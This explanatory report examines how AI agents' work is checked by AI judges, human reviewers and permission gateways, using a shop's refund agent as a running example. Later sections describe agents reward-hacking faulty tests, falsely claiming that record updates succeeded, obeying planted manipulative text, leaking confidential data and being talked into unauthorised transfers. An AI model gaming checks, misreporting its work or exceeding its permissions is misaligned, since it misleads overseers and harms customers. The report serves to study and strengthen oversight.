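An overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge that had the official answers to questions about legislation. It agreed with human raters on 88% of answers. From the published counts, it caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they left out some detail. A strict judge like this suits a shop that worries most about paying refunds it doesn't owe. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was too lenient when grading long written answers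 to a Polish legal exam. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored every answer higher than the examining committee did and missed many of the weaknesses in legal reasoning that the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the comparison suggests that an answer key helps less when the work is a long argument.

Some criteria are also easier to judge than others. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged an assistant's answers to questions about university policy, using the same policy passages as the assistant. For whether answers were grounded in those passages, GPT-5.4's average score was 1.67 out of 2 and human raters' was 1.63. For correctness, its average was 1.44 and theirs was 1.24, and its agreement with them on individual answers was only slightly better than chance. This is probably because the passages are enough to judge whether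 an answer is grounded in them, but not always whether it is correct.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had the same five AI judges and three people rate the same answers on several criteria. On task quality, the AI judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other, but this fell to 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria. So the shop should expect its judge to be less reliable on whether a reply is considerate, which is the question it wanted an AI judge for.

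### Why two judges may be no better than one

Suppose the shop adds a second judge, also with 80% sensitivity, and reviews any decision that either judge flags. If both judges miss the same wrong decisions, all 10 that the first one missed still get through. If their mistakes are independent, the second judge catches 8 of those 10, and only 2 of the 50 wrong decisions get through. But the judges' false alarms would then also fall on mostly different cases, raising the number of right decisions flagged from 95 to about 180.

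Real judges are somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of wrong decisions that each judge misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

For the shop's two judges, the number of wrong decisions missed by both is 2 + 8ρ.

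Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", reading each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its written answer. With one method of reading that activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, the shop's two judges would both miss 4.9 of the 50 wrong decisions if they came from the same family and 4.1 if they didn't, so buying the second judge from another developer would catch less than one more. In the experiment, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another method of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted varied much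 more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so the shop would do better to compare particular judges on its own cases than to choose by developer.

Larger panels also suffer from judges making the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

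People also disagree on many of those questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The nine models are also older than today's best, but better models may not be more independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large sets of test results and found that nearly every pair, when both models were wrong, chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The effect was stronger for more accurate models.

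Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change.

### When a model judges its own work

Using one model as both agent and judge is convenient, but it makes shared errors more likely. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked the anonymous answers from best to worst. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. Telling the judges who had written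 each answer reduced the gap slightly, so hiding the names doesn't prevent it. Doctors haven't finished grading the answers, so it isn't yet clear how often the judge was wrong and how often the other seven were.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as that a text contain no commas or that code pass a test. Some AI judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass failing work if it was their own. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing work as other models', even though 97% of its verdicts were right. A vote among five judges from different model families reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

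Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than favouritism. A model fails mostly on problems it finds hard, and it will probably misjudge answers to those problems whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats wrong answers from an equally capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after accounting for the quality of each model's work. If the agent and the judge share an error, the shop will send out a wrong refund whether or not the judge is biased.

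### Work shaped to pass the check

A company that tunes its agent to raise an AI judge's scores may get higher scores without serving its customers better. In Ansari and colleagues' rankings, answers twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher on average. Longer answers may be more complete, but the paper also describes an earlier experiment in which long medical answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. If a shop keeps whichever version of its refund agent scores best with such a judge, it may end up with longer replies and just as many wrong refunds.

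Agents can also cheat on a check, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a visible test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited code written just to pass a test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Honest agents reported the faulty test or submitted correct code that failed it. One way to cheat was to write code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

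Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Adding one sentence stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' earlier work. 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

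In one experiment, accurate review did not fully prevent cheating. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission to cheat and also shows them how. A "rejected" label removes the permission, but agents can still see how to pass the faulty test.

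An honest agent's warning about the faulty test worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. With the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had already been accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

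Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The results also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the percentages don't carry over to refunds, but the mechanism might. If refund agents can read past cases marked "approved", and one was approved because the agent wrote "damaged in transit" without evidence, other agents may learn to write the same phrase.

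### Making a second check count

Asking an AI judge the same question again adds little. Varying the prompts or adding randomness to the answers did not make Kohli's nine judges more independent. Mohammadi ran the step-by-step judge three times and took the majority vote, which tripled the time per case to 30 seconds and brought no measurable gain. All three runs missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed.

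A new prompt can help if it gives the judge a different task. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was right, the judge caught 138 of the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. It caught all 200 when the prompt told it to check each step. The shop could also add a judge that only checks whether each claim in the reply matches something the agent did. Mohammadi didn't test such a judge, but it would target the invented promises that the other judges missed.

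A second judge model is most useful when it is more accurate than the first judge, or when the first judge runs on the same model as the agent. It can't make up for missing facts. If a customer dropped a kettle at home and writes that it arrived cracked, two judges that read only the message will probably both approve the refund, even if different companies built them. The courier's photograph of an undamaged kettle would give either judge evidence against the claim.

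The shop can measure how much a second judge adds by running it on known wrong decisions that the first judge missed, and on a sample of right decisions to count the extra false alarms. In the worked example, an independent judge would catch 8 of the 10 missed decisions. If the second judge catches only one, the shop should probably spend the money on getting photographs from the courier instead.

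## How well do people check AI work?

In the example with the AI judge, employees reviewed 135 flagged refund decisions and corrected all 40 wrong ones, which cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. Real reviewers miss some errors. If the employees had caught only 4 in 10 of the wrong decisions they reviewed, 34 of the 1,000 decisions (3.4%) would still have been wrong. Two recent experiments measured detection rates close to 4 in 10, and a third measured a much lower one.

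### Redoing, inspecting and approving

"Human review" can mean three different tasks. One is to redo the work. An employee reads the customer's message, the order and the policy, decides whether to give a refund before seeing the agent's decision, and then compares the two decisions. This takes as long as handling the refund without an agent.

An employee who inspects an agent's work starts from the agent's decision and checks it against the evidence. For a refund, the employee might check whether the photograph shows a cracked lid and whether the quoted policy allows the refund. This is quicker than deciding the case from scratch, but the employee first sees the case as the agent presented it.

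An employee reviewing an agent's request sees something like "Refund $48 to order 20417?" and clicks yes or no. They will probably stop a $4,800 refund for a kettle, but they have little chance of noticing that the agent picked the wrong order, because nothing on the screen shows the mistake.

A company's records may show the same sign-off for all three, so the claim that "a person reviews every case" is weak evidence of how many errors that person would catch.

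### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that predates AI agents. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product but actually came from the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

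Wrong advice from a language model can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone than with the flawed advice.

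In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, giving a first answer, seeing an AI system's answer with its sources, and then giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, so these physicians did not reliably catch the AI's mistakes.

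Some professionals are much better at resisting AI errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings by pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and adopting its error did harm in only 12. Access to the evidence doesn't explain the difference, because the pathologists could examine the tissue images and the radiologists could examine the mammograms. The AI's suggestions may sway radiologists more easily because they rate mammograms on a graded scale.

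How well people check AI work also depends on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment counted only errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Someone reviewing an agent's report that a job is finished can make either error.

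### Losing vigilance when errors are rare

If the refund agent gets 99% of its decisions right, an employee who reviews 200 a day will see about two wrong ones. Errors this rare make it hard to keep checking carefully.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people who knew Python, most at an intermediate level, checked a coding agent's work. Each participant completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote a function. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a requirement in the task description. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

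The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

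Experts can do about as badly. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's grades for teaching videos and asked experts to check the grades. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct grades. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Even when they disagreed with the AI's grade, they rarely revised their own.

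### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

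A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 97% of commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would have a 97% approval rate. Measuring attention requires knowing which commands users should have refused.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

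Anthropic published these results to justify making that automated check the default, so it had a reason to want human review to look poor. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own systems would probably refuse more often. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse during the session, because the stakes didn't change.

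### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents in their daily work. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. Their oversight took four forms:

- **Control in advance:** they wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never do, such as delete certain files.
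- **Planning together:** they drafted and revised a plan with the agent before it wrote any code.
- **Monitoring:** they watched the agent work and stopped it if it went wrong. Few did this, probably because they gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly.
- **Review afterwards:** they read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections. This was the form they talked about most.

Developers found reviewing hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size in code an agent had written. Developers also had to reread all the code after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one problem might have changed something else.

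To cope, the developers took shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they trusted the agent, sometimes after checking that a second agent agreed.

These shortcuts can fail because agents sometimes misreport what they did, faulty code can pass its tests, and two agents can make the same error. The last shortcut is probably the riskiest because it removes human judgment where the developer is least able to notice a mistake.

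Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer to know how the code worked. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes, which is reasonable if nobody will depend on the result.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers now give agents much longer tasks, which makes skimming less adequate and monitoring more important.

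### Why a rational worker may not check

Weak review has causes other than carelessness. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes no psychological errors and still may not check the AI's work. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to an AI system, and s, the effort spent checking the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

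| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| p_w | Chance that the worker succeeds alone | 0.75 |
| p_a | Chance that the AI succeeds | 0.65 |
| α | Verification reliability: how good the worker is at finding AI errors | varies |
| β | Execution efficiency: how cheaply the worker does the task by hand | varies; 0.5 here |
| φ(s) | Chance of noticing an AI error with effort s | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
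| C_w | Worker's cost of doing the task | 5(1 − β) |
| C_v(s) | Worker's cost of checking | s |
| b_W, ℓ_W | Worker's gain from success and loss from failure | 8 and 6 |

The AI costs the worker nothing to use. If the worker delegates, the task can succeed because the AI got it right, or because the worker noticed an error and then redid the task correctly:

chance of success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

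With β = 0.5, the effort of doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5. Working alone therefore gives a payoff of 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, while delegating without checking gives 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The worker delegates, even though the success rate falls from 75% to 65%, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy.

Next, the worker decides whether to check. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14, the gain of 8 plus the avoided loss of 6. Redoing the task succeeds 75% of the time and costs 2.5, so each error noticed is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The AI fails 35% of the time, which makes the net benefit of checking:

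0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s = 2.8 × φ(s) − s

The first bit of effort raises φ at a rate of 2α, so checking is worthwhile only if 2.8 × 2α is greater than 1, or α is above 0.179. Workers below this threshold don't check at all. For workers above it, the best level of effort, s, satisfies (1 + 2αs)² = 5.6α.

| Verification reliability α | Effort s | AI errors noticed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
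| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71.0% |
| 0.47 | 0.66 | 38% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 70% | 83.4% |

A worker with α = 1 does better with the AI than alone. Workers with α between 0.179 and about 0.47 check the AI's work but still succeed less often than they would by hand. An employer that sees them checking might wrongly conclude that the process is safe.

The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's cost. When a weak checker delegates, the worker's payoff rises from 2.0 to 3.1, while the employer's falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

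A better AI system can even make results worse. For example, a more efficient worker (β = 0.8) who can't detect any AI errors gets a payoff of 3.5 from working alone and 3.1 from delegating, so they do the task by hand and succeed 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the payoff from delegating rises to 3.8. The worker then delegates, and the success rate on the task drops from 75% to 70%.

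These results depend on the strong assumptions that the worker knows how reliable the AI is, never rejects correct work, and redoes a failed task without being influenced by the AI's answer. Automation bias would violate the last assumption and make delegation look worse. The basic model also assumes that every task is equally hard.

The default values are illustrative, too. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate them from data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on 17 cases. With AI help, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The AI by itself matched them on 14. This fits the model, in which a worker gives up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

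Under the model, training against automation bias may have a limited effect, because employees may knowingly skip checks that take more effort than they are worth to them. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person who accepted AI work unchecked called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

### Improving review

Companies can make review easier, measure it, or give people more reason to do it well. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from single answers or tasks that take minutes, so it may overstate how well they would work for checking an agent that has run for hours.

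A reviewer can seem ineffective because the screen hid what they needed, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. For a refund, the shop could show the photograph, the delivery date and the relevant policy next to the agent's statements about each. This saves the reviewer from searching, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did.

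The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported each answer, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have come from harder questions. Sources were still a useful signal overall, as the AI was right on 93% of questions where most physicians saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others. The danger is evidence the agent has selected, such as half a sentence from the refund policy, so the shop should show the whole paragraph.

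What the screen emphasises also affects how well people check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on checking an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

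Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

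The final design built on the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it than with the original screen, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A company that measured only review time and user satisfaction would have considered this design a success.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is much better than the results for coding and grading. But simulation studies suggest that missing information is particularly hard to spot. A list of requirements should help most with these omissions, because it tells the reviewer what ought to be there.

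**Warning reviewers about doubtful answers.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw AI advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of them also saw the AI's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of about 6 points either way. The trial didn't separate the effects of the rating and the accuracy figure. Such warnings also depend on the other models not sharing the error, and a green light on a wrong answer could make reviewers less careful.

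**Reviewing small units of work.** The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately, keeping each change to a few files. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is the developers' own account, not a measured increase in errors found. Splitting can also go too far. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests. The plans may have been worse, but a plan also gives a person a decision to think about. For the refund agent, the natural unit to review is one complete case with its evidence. Asking an employee to approve each database lookup would mean more clicking but no more useful judgment.

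The shop can add decisions it knows are wrong to the review queue and count how many its employees catch. Suppose they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%, and find 12 real errors in the same period. The real total is then probably about 12 / 0.6 = 20, so they missed about eight. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. With 50 planted errors, the detection rate also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The shop must make sure that no money is sent when an employee approves a planted refund, much as Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw.

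Planted errors are a well-established way to measure review in experiments, but it is less clear that they improve it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. This may have been due to either feedback or practice. People quickly lose vigilance after a visible failure, which suggests that an occasional planted error wouldn't keep them alert for long.

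**Allowing enough time.** Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The figures show that many people stopped early, but not that a longer deadline would have helped them, because some of the extra time went on fixing the defect. In an extension of Huang and colleagues' model, a tight time limit rules out thorough checking and pushes workers towards delegating with less checking. If a proper inspection of a refund takes three minutes, an employee can do 120 in six hours. A quota of 300 in that time allows only 72 seconds each, so the shop shouldn't count those refunds as inspected. The problem gets worse when AI increases the work waiting for review, as has happened with code.

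The case for paying workers to check AI work carefully is theoretical. In Huang and colleagues' model, an employer can pay for checking if it can observe workers' effort. With the default values, covering half the cost of checking would halve the threshold for α from 0.179 to 0.089. A worker with α = 0.3 would check with full effort, and the success rate would rise from 71.0% to 74.8%. That is slightly below the 75% the same worker achieves alone, so the employer would do better to improve this worker's checking skill or let them do the task alone.

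If the shop pays reviewers for each error they find, they could earn more by objecting to good decisions. The shop could avoid this by scoring them on a mix of planted errors and cases it knows to be correct, and deducting for each false alarm.

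## How are an agent's actions checked before and after they take effect?

A bad payment can't wait in a queue for correction the way a bad draft can, so the shop needs effective checks before the money goes out and a way to find out quickly when a payment has gone wrong.

### Why actions are harder to verify

Many actions cannot be fully undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. That state must have been recorded in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. If a shop's agent adds a wrong note to an order, the shop can usually meet all three conditions. A mistaken refund fails the last one once the customer has the money. The shop can then only compensate, for example by charging the customer again.

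The right action also depends on records that keep changing. Suppose the agent sees that nobody has refunded the kettle and decides to refund it, but an employee refunds it by phone a minute later, before the agent's refund goes through. The agent's decision was correct at the time, but the customer gets paid twice. Undoing an action has the same problem. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. If the shop restored the whole order record after a bad refund, it could delete a new address the customer had provided in the meantime.

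Errors also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50), assuming the steps are independent and any error ruins the task. To complete the 50-step task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.98% of the time.

Real agents may do better than this formula, because failures cluster on particular tasks and agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. But an early mistake can make later steps wrong even though they look fine. If the agent picks the wrong order, it may look up that order's price correctly and refund that amount. A check right after the agent picks the order would catch the error before any money moves.

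### One refund, six checks

The shop could put the $48 kettle refund through six checks. Apart from the figure for the policy rule, the delays are rough estimates.

| Check | What it stops | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Actions outside the agent's job, such as changing prices | Misuse of a tool the agent needs | None per refund |
| Policy rule on each tool call | Refunds that are too large or too late | Wrong refunds within the limits | About 0.05 seconds |
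| Preview of the change | A wrong order or amount, if a person or program compares it with the request | Effects that the preview leaves out | Under a second |
| Human approval above $50 | Large errors that the reviewer notices | Small refunds and overlooked errors | Minutes to hours |
| Execution with an undo | Lasting losses from errors found quickly | Errors found too late | The length of any holding period |
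| Check of the payment record | Failed or duplicate payments | Payments that went through but that the shop didn't owe | Seconds to days |

**Limited permissions.** The agent's account can read only this customer's orders and call only one tool, which issues refunds. Prompting the agent to stay within its job is a much weaker control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that instructions and training make unauthorised attempts rarer, but enforcing permissions requires a control outside the model that can block the call.

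Permissions also have to cover every route to an action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that where a company puts a control determines which operations the control can block. If the agent also has a browser logged in to the payment company's website, it could issue a refund there, bypassing any rule attached to the refund tool.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that sits outside the model, between an agent and its tools. The gateway checks every call against written rules and refuses any call that no rule permits or that any rule forbids. In one example, one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Under these rules, the gateway refuses a $4,800 refund even if the customer has persuaded the agent to issue it.

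Such a rule can fail because of its wording or its inputs. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but it requires an amount below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. The 90-day rule has a more serious weakness, because the language model fills in the order date when it makes the tool call. If the agent enters a recent date for an old order, the rule lets the refund through. The shop should have the gateway take the date from the order database.

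Checking each action adds little delay. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds per decision for a similar product, excluding the customer's own network delay. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the product. The paper also describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest one. However, the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. The contest therefore shows that the check still blocks transfers when the model has been fooled, but not how much fraud would get past a policy loose enough to allow real refunds.

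A rule applied to each call separately also misses payments split into smaller ones. Twenty refunds of $48 total $960, but each one passes a $500 limit. *TraceGrant* (2026) proposes giving the agent a budget for the whole task and reducing it with each action. In *Agenra* (2026), an approved attempt uses up part of the agent's quota even if the tool then fails, so the agent can't exceed its limit by retrying when the outcome is unclear.

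The shop's own software should write the preview of an action from the shop's records, because an agent writing it might repeat its own mistake. For the kettle, the preview could show the order number, the item, the $48 refund and any earlier refunds on the same order. It should also show what the shop can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a screen that lists which completed steps an undo would reverse and marks those it can't.

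**An employee must approve refunds above a set amount.** The kettle refund is below the $50 threshold, so no employee sees it. A $900 refund for a coffee machine waits until an employee opens the queue, and the order may change in the meantime. When the employee approves the refund, the software should check again that the order is the same one and that nobody has already refunded it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes ZTAC, a system that does part of this. It identifies the exact record before authorising an action, then confirms at the moment of use that the action reaches that record.

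**Execution with an undo.** Payment systems offer little support for undoing a refund. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* gives businesses "a very short window" to cancel a card refund, and staff must do it by hand on Stripe's website. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* puts the window at 30 minutes, in a passage about its test environment. After that, Stripe says, the business would have to create a new charge to recover the money. The shop can make its own undo by holding each refund for an hour before sending it to Stripe. This adds little to the customer's wait, since card refunds usually take days to arrive.

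The shop also needs to avoid issuing the same refund twice when a connection fails and the agent tries again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how to attach a unique key to a request, so that repeating the request with the same key returns the first result instead of creating a second refund. This doesn't work if the agent makes up a new key for each attempt, so the shop's software should build the key from the order and the item.

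When Stripe accepts a refund request, the customer may still not have been paid. Stripe gives each refund a status, which can be pending, requires action, succeeded, failed or canceled. If the shop's Stripe balance is too low, Stripe holds a card refund as pending, while refunds to other payment methods fail. After sending the request, a program should keep checking the status until it is final.

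### When an agent says it is done

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on Era, a product that simulates a company's business software and data. The agents had access to ten simulated systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for staff chat. A gateway let them read everything but blocked and recorded every change they attempted. In most tasks, the gateway also returned a message that nothing had changed. In a few, it returned the normal success message.

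Each of the 41 tasks contained something that could lead the agent to misbehave. In one, a user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic it had done so. The gateway rejected the correction, so the agent should have reported the failure. In 10 of 57 runs, it instead told the clinic that the record was up to date. Some tasks had a harmless version, in which the request was proper and refusing it counted as a violation. Programs flagged suspicious runs, and a person read every flagged run and made the final decision.

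Sadon and colleagues ran 19 models three times on each task. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, and every model had at least one.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Runs that did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | 72% |
| Nova Pro | 23% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42% | 50% |
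| Kimi K3 | 55% | 37% |

The top four models' violation rates are too close to rank them. Amazon's Nova Pro had a low violation rate partly because it often did not complete the task. About half its runs ended with the task incomplete and no rule broken.

The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record, which agents made in 290 runs. In 266 runs, the agent followed false or manipulative text that the researchers had planted in company records. In 249 runs, the agent sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, and 18 of the 19 models did this at least once. For example, 12 models told a customer the company's confidential score for how likely that customer was to leave.

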